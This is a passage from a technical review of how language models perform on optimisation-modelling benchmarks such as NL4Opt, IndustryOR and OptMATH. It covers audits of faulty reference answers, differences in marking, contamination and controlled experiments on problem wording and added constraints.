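Scores on NL4Opt, EasyLP and NLP4LP are close to the highest achievable, which is probably somewhat below 100% because some reference answers are wrong. A difference of a few points between two models on these benchmarks means little. Even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scores 93.6% on the copy of EasyLP that Lin and colleagues used.

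Language models still make errors on some versions of textbook optimisation problems. Liu and colleagues rebuilt NLP4LP and Mamo problems so that the model has to work out some of the numbers from accompanying data. The best score among the models they tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6, was 0.77 on a scale that gives partial credit for close answers.

The three best models' scores on ComplexLP are now nearly as close. Only part of the rise from 23% in 2024 to 93%, apparently the largest on any of these sets, comes from better models. GPT-4o itself scores 54% in Lin and colleagues' test, 58% in Xiao and colleagues' and 61% in *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (2026). All three use cleaned copies of the set, and their prompts and marking also differ from Mamo's. Changes to the test therefore seem to account for about half of the rise.

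Models still get many problems wrong on IndustryOR, OptMATH and ComplexOR. The five models in the September test scored between 63% and 67% on IndustryOR, a range too narrow to tell them apart well. Their scores differ much more on OptMATH, where Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are 20 points apart. On ComplexOR, the best score in the April test is 72.2%, from o3, which solved 13 of the 18 problems left in that copy. With so few problems, each one is worth more than five points.

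OptiBench scores are harder to interpret because they depend so much on the marking. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 89.6% in April, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro got 66.1% in September on a set of the same size. The September test's stricter tolerance probably explains the lower score, since a correct formulation can fail when the reference answer is rounded to the nearest cent.

Two other results suggest the same thing. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, scored 60.0% on OptiBench in the September test and 61.8% in Jinnai's, both with a tolerance of one part in a million, but 85.1% with the 5% tolerance. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen models eight attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 70.1% of OptiBench this way, and the 32-billion-parameter model 70.3%. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to score almost the same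 unless something other than ability limits their scores. If so, GPT-5.5's 69.6% in a single attempt may be close to the maximum under that marking.

### Why the same model gets different scores

Comparisons between papers are unreliable on the other sets too. GPT-4o scores 93.6% on EasyLP in the test by Lin and colleagues but 77.2% in *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs*, although both percentages are consistent with a 545-problem version of the set. Qwen3-32B scores 46.9% on ComplexLP in one test, 50.2% in another and 66.0% in a third.

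Some of the variation in scores comes from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on NL4Opt with two prompts. It scored 91.8% when it had to write a formulation and pass it to Gurobi, but 72.7% when it could choose between a solver, a special-purpose exact algorithm and a heuristic search. The main comparison reports the lower score for this model, so the larger models probably had the prompt with the choice too. If so, their scores on the easy sets may be too low. Some of their correct answers may also come from programs that contain no formulation, which would make the scores a less direct measure of modelling.

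Shared leaderboards would remove many of these differences. Xiao and colleagues keep one for their cleaned copies. Kadıoğlu, Uppuluri and Singirikonda (2026), in *Text2Model*, keep another for a collection that combines problems from NL4Opt, NLP4LP, Mamo, ComplexOR and IndustryOR with others. The language models they test write MiniZinc, a modelling language that many solvers accept. MiniZinc is much less common than Python, so a low score there could mean that a model writes MiniZinc poorly.

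Even within one paper, scores are sometimes lower on simpler problems. *ORPilot* (2026) presents an agent system that guides a language model from the description to a solved problem. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system solved 75.0% of the industrial problems in IndustryOR and 73.2% of the two-variable problems in NL4Opt. Weak modelling can hardly explain the lower score on NL4Opt.

A possible reason is that, for many NL4Opt questions, the scoring script checks a different quantity from the one the question asks for. The printer problem asks how many printers of each kind to make, but the script checks the profit, so a program that prints the best plan, "20 15", is marked wrong.

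Jinnai found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 73.2% on OptMATH but only 17.6% on NL4Opt. In 78% of its NL4Opt failures, the program printed the plan instead of the optimal value, even though the prompt asked for the value. If all those plans were correct, counting them would raise its NL4Opt score to about 82%.

### The same problems in Japanese

Jinnai built JOR-Bench, published in July 2026, mainly to find out whether the language of a problem affects models' scores. It contains Japanese versions of NL4Opt, ComplexLP, IndustryOR, OptiBench and OptMATH, 1,319 problems in all. GPT-OSS-120B translated the problems, and Jinnai corrected the translations by hand. Seven open models then answered every problem in both languages by writing Python programs, normally with OR-Tools, Google's free optimisation library.

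On average, accuracy was 0.3 percentage points lower in Japanese, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Only 7 of the 35 combinations of model and problem set showed a statistically significant difference, and about two would be expected by chance. Four were declines and three were improvements. For example, Qwen3-8B gained 13.5 points on IndustryOR, while Qwen3-32B lost 9.4 points on NL4Opt.

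The largest decline was 10.6 points on NL4Opt, for CAT-Thinking, a small model that Jinnai had trained to reason in Japanese. The model often made mistakes in reporting its answers. In one problem, rescuers carry ducks away from an oil spill by boat and canoe and want to minimise the total time, for which the reference answer is 1,160 minutes. Given the Japanese version, CAT-Thinking found the right plan, 12 boat trips and 23 canoe trips, but printed those two numbers instead of the total time. The question in Japanese is how many times to use each vessel, and Jinnai argues that the English wording suggests more strongly that the total time is wanted. Qwen3-32B lost points on NL4Opt in the same way.

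Swallow-8B, a weaker, Japanese-focused model built on Qwen3, failed to produce a recognisable block of code for 47.5% of the ComplexLP problems in Japanese and 37.9% in English.

In both languages, many failures on ComplexLP came from the Python library the programs used. GPT-OSS-120B solved 74.9% of the English problems, and another 18.7% failed because its programs called an outdated part of OR-Tools. These calls and missing code together account for four fifths of its failures. In 2024 most failures were files that ran, but this result shows that the pattern does not hold for every model and format. The choice of library also changed the ranking of the models. The Qwen3 models beat the Swallow models of the same size by more than 20 points on the English version with OR-Tools, but the Swallow models scored higher at both sizes with PuLP, another Python library.

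A model can also keep the same average score while solving different problems. Swallow-32B solved 42.0% of OptMATH in English and 45.1% in Japanese, but only 19% in both languages. That is the overlap expected if success in one language were unrelated to success in the other (0.42 × 0.45 = 0.19). Jinnai suggests that each language helps the model with different problems. Variation between attempts could produce the same result, and attempts vary a lot on OptMATH. In the English-only test by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B solved 17.5% of the set with one attempt and 42.2% with eight. Comparing two English runs of Swallow-32B would show how much of the difference comes from the language.

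## Errors in the benchmarks themselves

A low score on IndustryOR or OptMATH can mean that the language model formulated the problems badly, or that the problems or their reference answers are faulty. Two audits published in 2025 found faults in about half of IndustryOR. In May 2025, before the audits, *Solver-Informed RL* (2025), which introduced the SIRL training method, had described the errors in both test sets as "minor".

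### Two audits

In August 2025, Xiao and colleagues reported on errors in seven benchmarks. At least three of their eleven experts checked each benchmark by hand. They found problem descriptions with logical errors, parameters too poorly defined for the problem to be solved, and wrong reference answers.

A month later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OptiMind*, reported on three of the hardest sets. Operations-research faculty and PhD students reviewed each set four times over a month and logged every change. The team wanted to repair the problems rather than delete them, so they counted every problem that needed a correction or clarification.

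| Set | Faulty according to Xiao and colleagues (minimum) | Faulty according to the OptiMind team |
|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | 54.0% | 50% |
| Mamo ComplexLP | 23.7% | 51% |
| OptMATH | – | 41% |
| NL4Opt | 26.4% | – |
| ComplexOR | 24.3% | – |
| NLP4LP | 21.7% | – |
| OptiBench | 16.0% | – |
| Mamo EasyLP | 8.1% | – |

The audits report similar error rates for IndustryOR but different ones for ComplexLP. Part of the difference probably comes from how they define an error, because 43 of the 106 ComplexLP problems counted as faulty in OptiMind leave it unclear whether the variables must be whole numbers. Excluding those problems could lower the OptiMind rate to about 30%.

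The survey's error rates are minimums, and its cleaned collection leaves out more problems than those rates imply. *Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (Rossi and Prestwich, 2026) takes its test problems from that collection and lists 42 from IndustryOR, 18 from ComplexOR and 351 from OptiBench. Compared with the original sets, IndustryOR has lost 58 problems, ComplexOR 19 and OptiBench 254, but the published error rates account for only 54, 9 and 97. The survey team may have found more faults later or removed doubtful problems as well as faulty ones.

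### Kinds of error

The OptiMind team sorted its faults into categories. The table leaves out the smaller ones, and a few problems have more than one fault.

| Fault | IndustryOR (100 problems) | ComplexLP (211) | OptMATH (166) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | 25 | 42 | 10 |
| Missing data | 0 | 15 | 48 |
| Ambiguous wording | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| Unclear whole-number requirement | 4 | 43 | 0 |
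| Infeasible | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Any fault | 50 | 106 | 68 |

Missing data is the main fault in OptMATH. One problem is to find the cheapest assignment of aircraft to routes, but its description gives the costs of only the first two pairings, followed by "and so on". OpenAI's reasoning models filled such gaps with plausible invented numbers. The OptiMind team put those numbers into the problem descriptions and checked the results by hand.

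Ambiguous wording can leave the objective unclear. An IndustryOR problem about where to build facilities asks for a plan that minimises costs and maximises the area covered, but building more facilities increases both. Another IndustryOR problem had no objective, so the team added the goal of minimising pollution.

Some wrong reference answers are easy to check. In one OptMATH problem, City 6 has two spare units of medical supplies and City 2 has one, while City 3 needs two units and City 0 needs one. Shipping costs 1 per unit from City 6 to City 3 and 2 per unit from City 2 to City 0, for a total of 4, but the reference answer was 6. ComplexLP still had 42 wrong answers after Huang and colleagues corrected 40 formulations before publishing it. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) also reports wrong answers to several of ComplexLP's travelling-salesman problems.

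The infeasible problems include a computer lab that needs exactly one student on duty for 14 hours a day, Monday to Friday. Six students can each work at most two shifts a week, so they can cover at most 12 shifts, but the lab needs at least 13. Given the hours the students have free, no two of them can cover Monday, Wednesday or Friday, so each of those days needs three shifts, and Tuesday and Thursday need two each. Another infeasible problem in IndustryOR had 472.3 as its reference answer, so a language model that correctly reported that no plan exists would have been marked wrong.

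It is harder to settle whether a problem requires whole-number answers. In an IndustryOR problem, a company earns £30 on each unit of product A, which takes 6 hours to make, and £10 on each unit of B, which takes 3. It has 40 hours of production time and must make at least three times as many units of B as of A. A unit of A takes up four times as much storage space as a unit of B, and at most four units of A can be stored.

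The original reference answer, £146.67, comes from making 1⅓ units of A and 10⅔ of B. The OptiMind paper attributes this to unclear whole-number requirements and corrects the answer to £160. But £160 comes from 2⅔ units of A and 8 of B, so it also uses a fractional quantity, and it is possible only if B takes up no storage space. In whole units, the best profit is £140 if the products share the storage and £150 if only A uses it. The problem has four possible answers because its wording leaves open whether units must be whole and whether B uses storage, and the corrected answer is not clearly better than the original.

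One way to handle ambiguous problems is to accept more than one answer. The OptiMind team's cleaned files list several reference answers for a problem when more than one reading is reasonable. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* solves each formulation both with and without whole-number variables and passes it if either result matches. This rule is fairer when a problem is ambiguous, but it also passes formulations with real errors. For example, it would pass the workshop formulation without its "Generals" lines, although the number of desks must clearly be whole.

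### How far the clean-ups agree

The SIRL team rewrote questions and answers and kept all 100 IndustryOR problems, while the survey's collection keeps 42. According to *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026), the corrected SIRL release of ComplexLP has 203 problems. The OptiMind version has 210.

The OptiMind team compared its version of IndustryOR with SIRL's and found five problems in SIRL's that were still faulty. Scores on the two versions differ by much more than five problems can explain. The team tested the same models, with one attempt per problem, on its own versions and on those from SIRL, the survey and the makers of LogiOR, another benchmark.

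| Model | IndustryOR: OptiMind | SIRL | LogiOR | Survey | ComplexLP: OptiMind | SIRL | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7 | 69.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 87.9 | 72.6 | 65.8 |
| o4-mini | 72.4 | 61.3 | 66.3 | 68.3 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 58.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.2 | 54.3 | 59.9 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 60.4 | 68.1 |
| SIRL-Gurobi-32B | 49.3 | 29.3 | 38.9 | 47.9 | 63.8 | 53.1 | 83.1 |

GPT-5 scores 13 points higher on OptiMind's version of IndustryOR than on SIRL's. Most of the gap probably comes from problems that the OptiMind team did not consider wrong in SIRL's version, but still clarified or gave several accepted answers.

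Another result from the same paper fits this explanation. Giving the models short written reminders of common mistakes, such as requiring whole numbers when the problem does not, raised GPT-5's score from 65.8% to 85.6% on the survey's version of ComplexLP and from 72.6% to 88.2% on SIRL's, but only from 87.9% to 92.6% on OptiMind's. So many of GPT-5's failures on the first two versions probably came from using different conventions from the reference answers, which a reminder can fix.

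Some ambiguity remains after cleaning. Rossi and Prestwich ran their GPT-5.3-Codex system 20 times on each of 15 problems, 10 of which came from the survey's cleaned versions of NL4Opt and OptiBench. The system was correct in at least 85% of runs on 13 problems. On the other two, it was correct in 70% and 60% of runs because it alternated between two plausible formulations, for example with and without whole-number variables.

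The number of problems a paper lists is not always the number tested. Lin and colleagues list 42 validated IndustryOR problems, but their scores on that benchmark include 51.0% and 67.0%, which are impossible with 42 problems and consistent with 100. Their OptiBench scores do fit the 403 problems they list. Those 403 are two thirds of the original set, so cleaning, along with the looser tolerance, probably helped to raise their April scores on OptiBench.

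### What faulty problems do to a score

Suppose that a share w of the problems is faulty, that a model solves a share r of the sound ones, and that its answers match the reference on a share c of the faulty ones. Its score is then

(1 − w) × r + w × c.

If 40% of the reference answers are wrong and a model never matches them, the highest score it can get is 60%. A model that scores 45% has then solved three quarters of the problems with correct reference answers.

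The right value for w is lower than the audits' headline rates, because a model can still pass some faulty problems. For example, it can pass an ambiguous problem by choosing the same reading as the reference. If only wrong reference answers rule out a pass, the OptiMind counts imply a maximum score of 75% on the original IndustryOR and 80% on the original ComplexLP. On OptMATH, a model would also have to guess missing data, so the maximum is about 65%.

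The best of the September 2026 scores on OptMATH was 60.2%, from Claude Opus 4.8. Zhang and colleagues used all 166 problems, and the missing data had probably not been restored, because the SIRL clean-up had concentrated on NL4Opt and IndustryOR. If so, Opus 4.8 solved most of the solvable problems. The missing data do not explain why GPT-5.5 scored 20 points lower on the same problems.

Wrong reference answers can also raise a score. If a language model wrote the reference program, another model might make the same mistake and pass. This makes c greater than zero, and the model gains points for an error.

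The OptiMind team measured the effect of cleaning the benchmarks. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored 40% to 60% on the three original sets and 70% to 90% on the corrected ones, using the same method of answering. The upper end of that range seems to come from runs in which the model could read the solver's output and revise its program four times. With a single attempt, it scored 65% to 67% on the corrected sets. Experts also read 30 randomly chosen outputs from the team's own trained model that had matched the corrected answers, and found all 30 formulations correct. With a sample of 30, several per cent of the matching answers could still come from wrong formulations.

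### Test problems in the training data

Contamination would raise scores. It occurs when a model's training data includes test problems, or paraphrases, translations or discussions of them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists teaching materials and solution write-ups among the sources of contamination, which matters here because many of the optimisation problems come from textbooks. The computer-lab problem still refers to "Table 5-9", a number that makes sense only in a book.

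The evidence that contamination is common comes mostly from other fields. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool that searches web text for exact matches, found problems from tests such as GSM8K (school mathematics) online, usually with their answers. Blogs or papers had quoted some of the problems as examples. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, forums and other datasets, so publishing a new set of problems helps only for a while.

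A common test is to reword the problems and see whether scores fall. *MathConstruct* (2025) did this for competition mathematics. Scores hardly changed, and the largest gap, 4 points for o1-mini, was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing twelve models.

Jinnai's Japanese translations are a similar test for optimisation. The average score was almost the same in both languages, so the open models probably did not rely on memorising the English text. However, a model that had learned the solution to a textbook problem could apply it in either language.

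A model that had memorised the published answers would reproduce the wrong ones and lose points when they were corrected. GPT-OSS-20B gained points after the corrections, so its score did not come mainly from memorised answer keys. It may still have seen the textbook problems with correct solutions in training.

Generated benchmarks avoid published problems by creating new ones from fresh numbers, as Huang and colleagues did for part of Mamo. Wrong reference answers should also be rarer, because a solver computes the answer from the same formulation that the problem description is meant to convey. The description can still leave out information, which may be why so many OptMATH descriptions say "and so on".

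A problem with new numbers is still familiar to a model that has trained on others of the same type. OptiMind found that the second-order cone problems in OptMATH, which are nonlinear, were essentially copies of one template. A model trained on output from the same generator would have an advantage on them even if it had seen none of the test problems.

Models often score much lower on generated problems than on the older sets, but that alone does not show that the older sets are contaminated. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 problems from the OPT-Engine generator, and it solved 16%, compared with 93.6% on EasyLP. They had chosen those problems for their size or unusual constraints, so difficulty could account for the whole drop. Separating contamination from difficulty would take new problems that match the old ones in size and structure.

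### Which published conclusions survive

The finding that strong models have nearly mastered simple word problems holds despite these errors. EasyLP has the lowest error rate of the sets the survey checked, and the September 2026 models score between 90% and 94% on it. Contamination could have raised scores on textbook problems, but it is unlikely to explain a result seen across so many models and versions.

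The claim that leading models fail on a third or more of the harder problems is much weaker. Five models from 2026 scored between 63% and 67% on IndustryOR, but GPT-5, an older model, scored 67% to 70% on three cleaned versions of the set and 83% on the fourth. A good part of this apparent limit on models therefore probably comes from the reference answers and the conventions behind them.

When models take the same version of a benchmark and the gap between them is large, their ranking usually holds on other corrected versions. GPT-5 beats o4-mini by 10 points on the OptiMind version of IndustryOR but loses by 1.6 on the survey's version, which has so few problems that the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way. The reversal on ComplexLP is more worrying, because SIRL-Gurobi-32B leads GPT-5 by 17 points on the survey's version and trails it by 24 on OptiMind's. A claim that a small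 specialised model beats a general one therefore needs support from more than one corrected version of a benchmark.

Models still make modelling errors on the corrected benchmarks. When GPT-5 could read the solver's output and revise its program four times, its score on the corrected OptMATH rose from 81.8% to 89.9%. On the corrected IndustryOR it rose from 82.7% to 83.2%, so it still missed about one problem in six. Some of those misses may come from ambiguous problems that four rounds of review did not catch, but most are probably formulations that run normally and give a plausible wrong answer, so the solver's output gives little sign of the error.

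## Experiments that change one feature of an optimisation problem

Benchmark scores do not show why a language model gets a formulation wrong. Two IndustryOR problems can differ in length, topic, number of constraints and clarity at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause of an error. Experimenters who generate their own problems can change one feature and hold the others fixed.

Chen and colleagues built OPT-Engine to run experiments of this kind. It covers ten standard problem types, of which five are linear programs (inventory, portfolio allocation, production, transportation and pollution control) and five need whole-number variables (travelling salesman, knapsack, bin packing, job-shop scheduling and network flow). A setting controls the size of each instance, such as the number of cities to visit or the number of days in an inventory plan. A program draws random data, a solver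 computes the reference answer, and a template turns the data into text. A language model can then rewrite the text as a story, and a second language model and a rule-based program compare the story with the original. The team generated ten instances at each size.

### Solving with and without a solver

Chen and colleagues first compared three ways of answering. In the text condition, the language model worked out the optimal value in writing. In the Python condition, it could write a program but not call an optimisation solver. In the solver condition, it wrote a formulation as Gurobi code, and Gurobi solved it. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from late 2025, on three problem types, and how often its plans for the hard instances were feasible.

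| Problem | Method | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | Hard, feasible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | Text | 58.3 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 64.0 |
| | Python | 85.0 | 70.0 | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| | Solver | 91.7 | 86.0 | 80.0 | 88.0 |
| Knapsack | Text | 89.2 | 78.0 | 45.6 | 61.8 |
| | Python | 87.7 | 83.3 | 78.6 | 87.1 |
| | Solver | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 100.0 |
| Network flow | Text | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
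| | Python | 90.0 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| | Solver | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The percentages are consistent with samples of about 50 hard travelling-salesman instances and 20 hard network-flow instances, so the 75% is probably 15 out of 20 and has a wide margin of error. The differences between the text and solver results are far too large for that margin to matter.

Reasoning in text failed in different ways on different problems. With four cities, DeepSeek-V3.2 listed all three possible round trips and chose the shortest. With eight cities, which allow 2,520 round trips, it went to the nearest unvisited city each time and then looked for improvements in text. Its answers got longer as the number of cities grew, then shorter just before accuracy collapsed. On the hard instances, its round trips were about 12% longer than the shortest possible.

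A network-flow plan is a table of shipments in which each row must add up to what a warehouse holds and each column to what a store needs, so one arithmetic error makes the plan infeasible. Even on the easy instances, 60% of the plans worked out in text broke a constraint.

Accuracy understates how useful the text answers to the knapsack problems were. On the hard instances, the optimality gap averaged only 0.42%, but OPT-Engine counts answers as wrong if their error exceeds 0.1%. A more serious problem is that more than a third of the plans exceeded the weight limit.

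The Python results are less clear to interpret. A program that tries every tour is fast for eight cities but impractical for fifteen, which have nearly 44 billion tours, so part of the decline may come from slow algorithms. The ban on solvers was also loose. Chen and colleagues' ICML slides list NumPy and itertools as the permitted tools, but their paper mentions SciPy, which includes solvers for linear programs. Some of the network-flow successes in Python may therefore have come from a solver.

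GPT-5.1 showed the same trends. On small instances, Qwen3-4B-Instruct did better reasoning in text than using a solver because its Gurobi code so often failed to run. The solver's advantage is also harder to see on textbook-size problems. GPT-5.1 solved 54% of IndustryOR in text and 65% with a solver, a much smaller gap than on OPT-Engine's larger instances.

In February 2026, *ConstraintBench* tested six other models without a solver on a broader set of 200 planning tasks, 20 from each of ten fields. Each model had to return a complete plan for a task in one reply.

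| Model | Feasible plans (%) | Feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0 | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 21.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5 | 12.5 |
| o4-mini | 50.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5 | 8.5 |

Results varied greatly between fields. On average, 83% of the plans for choosing a mix of products were feasible, but only one of the 120 plans for assigning crews was. In vehicle routing, the most common violation was ignoring customers' delivery times.

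Some of the failures may come from the test itself. In facility location, where a company decides which centres to open and which customers each one serves, 102 of the 120 plans were feasible but none came within 0.1% of the optimum. The typical plan cost about 9% more than the optimum. The paper's sample prompt requires exactly one centre to serve each customer, but the reference formulation allows several centres to share a customer's demand. If capacity is tight, sharing can make the reference plan cheaper than any plan the prompt allows.

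In project planning, only 8% of plans were feasible, and most violations were tasks scheduled for too short a time. All six models made this error on nearly every task. They may have misunderstood durations, as the paper concludes, but a different convention for counting periods could produce the same pattern. A task that runs from period 3 to period 5 lasts three periods if both ends count and two if only one does. In bin packing, many plans used bins that did not exist, with names such as "b2-1". This looks like a numbered copy of bin type b2, so these models may have treated each type as having several bins.

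Each model also gave a wrong objective value for its own plan on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro found a correct assignment but gave an objective value 2.3 times the true one.

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) reports similar trouble when models set a power grid's generators to meet demand within the grid's physical limits. Without tools, the models often failed to give a valid output or satisfy basic constraints. Even after training on such problems, they made larger errors on grids with a component out of service, which the training data did not include. The paper attributes this to memorisation and suggests that language models should write the formulation and leave the calculation to a solver.

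### Harder wording, a constant and an extra constraint

If a solver does the calculation, most of the remaining errors should be in the formulation or the code. To find their causes, Chen and colleagues made three kinds of change to the travelling-salesman, knapsack and inventory problems and tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 both in text and with a solver.

The first experiment made the wording harder and kept the numbers and constraints the same. Difficulty was measured by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For the travelling-salesman problem, perplexity rose from 13.2 in the easiest version to 22.6 in the hardest, but accuracy stayed about the same.

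This is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. The easiest version describes a delivery service that has to visit four cities and return to the start. The hardest calls the problem "a canonical TSP instance" and asks for "a shortest Hamiltonian tour". A layperson would find that harder, but it may be easier for a language model trained on operations-research papers, because the text names the problem. The experiment shows that technical vocabulary does little harm, but it did not test other kinds of difficulty, such as those in a rambling email from a depot manager.

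The second change added a constant to the objective, which alters the value of the best plan but not the plan itself. The driver had to cover 10 extra kilometres whatever the route, the hiker got a fixed bonus for packing at least one item, and the inventory plan had a fixed operating cost. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three problems. However, adding a constant is about the easiest change to an objective, since it affects no variable or constraint. A discount for large orders or a penalty for late delivery would be a much harder test.

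The third change added one or two simple constraints. In the travelling-salesman problem, there was no road between cities 0 and 1, and the tour had to use exactly one of two other roads. The inventory problem got a limit on one day's order and a minimum stock on another day. In the knapsack problem, the hiker had to take exactly one of items 1 and 2, and taking item 3 reduced the rucksack's capacity by 2 kg. Let xᵢ be 1 if the hiker takes item i and 0 otherwise, let wᵢ and vᵢ be its weight and value, and let C be the capacity. The formulation becomes

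maximise Σ vᵢxᵢ

subject to x₁ + x₂ = 1 and Σ wᵢxᵢ ≤ C − 2x₃, with every xᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

The original problem has only the constraint Σ wᵢxᵢ ≤ C. The variant needs no new variables and is no harder for Gurobi to solve, but accuracy fell clearly on all three problems, both when the models answered in text and when they used a solver. The paper shows the drop in graphs and doesn't give its size in numbers.

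Suppose the rucksack holds 10 kg and there are four items, weighing 4, 3, 3 and 2 kg and worth 10, 7, 8 and 4 points. In the original problem, the best choice is items 1, 2 and 3, worth 25 points. With the added constraints, it is items 2, 3 and 4, which weigh 8 kg and are worth 19 points. A formulation that leaves out the reduced capacity gives 22, and one that leaves out the choice between items 1 and 2 gives 21, so answer matching catches both errors. If the language model writes "at most one" instead of "exactly one", the answer is still 19 and answer matching misses the error.

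Omitting the added constraints in the travelling-salesman problem usually changes the answer. If ten cities are numbered without regard to location, city 2 has 36 possible pairs of neighbours on the shortest tour without those constraints, and only 14 of these pairs contain exactly one of cities 1 and 3. That tour therefore satisfies the new requirement in at most 39% of instances, and a formulation that omits the requirement fails in most of the others.

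### What else could cause the drop

Chen and colleagues conclude that language models rely on patterns tied to familiar textbook problems, which are probably common in their training data, rather than fully reasoning about constraints. Accuracy would then fall because the new constraints create combinations the models have rarely seen. Their experiment doesn't rule out simpler explanations.

Each added condition gives a model another chance to make a mistake, even if the condition is familiar. If a model solves 95% of the original problems and handles each of two added conditions correctly 90% of the time, its accuracy falls to 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 77%. To separate this effect from that of unfamiliarity, the researchers could have added a constraint that also appears in textbooks, such as a volume limit alongside the weight limit. If accuracy had fallen just as much, unfamiliarity could not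 be the reason.

The added text may also be ambiguous. The printed template for the travelling-salesman problem labels cities with letters, while the added constraints use numbers, such as "city 0" and "city 1". The solver's reference counts from zero, so city 1 is the second city. A reader who takes city 1 to be city A would put both constraints on the wrong roads. Some instances may not have had this mismatch, since one printed answer from DeepSeek-V3.2 numbers the cities itself.

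The inventory constraint requires a minimum "on-hand inventory" on a certain day, which could mean the stock after the morning's delivery or the stock left in the evening. The reference formulation uses the evening stock for this minimum and the morning stock for the warehouse's capacity. The knapsack constraints have no obvious ambiguity, so the drop on them is better evidence of a real weakness.

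In the text condition, the extra constraints also make the search harder. A tour built by always going to the nearest city may require the missing road. Lower accuracy in this condition could reflect poorer search, so only the solver condition tests formulation.

Code errors make the results of the solver condition harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues say that some failed attempts omitted constraints, but not how many. On the original travelling-salesman problem, 86.4% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs ran, and about 86% of its answers were correct, averaged over all sizes. If those figures come from the same runs, almost every program that ran was right, and almost all the failures were crashes. However, the paper's feasibility figures average 94%, which is impossible if only 86.4% of programs ran, so the 86.4% probably comes from different runs than the correctness and feasibility figures.

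Chance is a less plausible explanation, because the drop appears in three problem types and for both models. The gap at any one size is weak evidence, since with ten instances at each size, a model whose true accuracy is 80% will often score 70% or 90%.

### Familiar problems in new words

Disguising famous problems tests the memorisation explanation more directly. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, did this with ten problems from CSPLib, a public library of constraint problems, plus Sudoku. They asked GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 for MiniZinc programs, with one attempt each and no worked examples. One version of each problem changed the story, so Sudoku became a game about queens in different costumes on a chessboard. Another version also added a distracting sentence. They marked the programs by hand and counted one as correct if it clearly attempted the right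 problem, even if it expressed some constraints wrongly.

| Version | Claude 4 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (of 11) | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| New story | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| New story and distraction | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Each model was also given the first half of a problem's description and asked to write the rest. Claude 4 produced a close match for five problems, GPT-4 for four and DeepSeek-R1 for six, which suggests that these descriptions were in the training data.

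If memory explained the results, a new story should hurt performance most on the problems that a model could complete. The evidence is mixed. All three models could complete the car-sequencing problem, in which a factory schedules cars with different options, and all three failed when the cars became knapsacks with accessories. All three could also complete Sudoku, but the new story did not hurt their performance on it. None could complete the secret-shopper problem, yet all three failed when police officers replaced the shop workers. That version also left out some redundant numbers that had probably made the constraints easier to see.

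The wording may also explain the car-sequencing failures. Every model wrote a single total demand, but the problem needed a separate demand for each type of knapsack. The rewritten text says that a company must make "a certain number of different knapsacks", which a careful human could also read as one total.

Some of the distracting sentences arguably changed the task. In car sequencing, the distracting sentence gave the company's goal as maximising the number of items in each knapsack, and all three models wrote a maximisation problem. Pellegrino and Mauro mark this as wrong because the original problem requires only a valid schedule. In a problem about fitting advertisement panels onto printing templates, the distracting sentence mentioned that misalignment in cutting might make some arrangements infeasible. Claude 4 and GPT-4 invented constraints for this. DeepSeek-R1 left it out, explaining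 that the text gave no specific constraint, which is a better judgement. Pellegrino and Mauro acknowledge that ambiguity in their rewritten problems could explain some of the decline.

Their results do not contradict OPT-Engine's finding that wording matters little, because the harder OPT-Engine texts still stated the goal and all the numbers explicitly. Pellegrino and Mauro also found that changes in wording mattered little when a description kept its mathematical formula. When a problem about arranging musical notes became one about DNA samples, all three models still formulated it correctly, and none was misled by an irrelevant detail about temperature. Models seem to handle a change of story better when the mathematics is explicit, although the study has only a few such problems and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

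### Errors counted by component

Changing one feature at a time shows when accuracy falls, and counting the errors in each part of a formulation shows where they occur. *Teaching LLMs to Think Mathematically* (Abdel-Rahman, Alslman and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-4o and DeepSeek on computer-network problems partly by how much the generated text overlapped with a reference. Like NL4Opt's text matching, this can lower the score of a correct formulation. A later study by Refai and Ahmed, which shares an author with that one, scored the variables, constraints and objective separately, using the precision and recall described earlier.

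In October 2025, researchers tested GPT-5 and two small open models, DeepSeek Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on four ComplexOR problems. In order of difficulty, these were: a knapsack problem, assigning aircraft to routes, finding the cheapest diet, and scheduling aircraft landings. Each model received six prompts per problem, giving 24 formulations per model. The researchers had refined the prompts until they produced accurate formulations, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. The table counts the formulations that contained everything in the reference formulation, and those whose optimal value matched the reference value to two decimal places.

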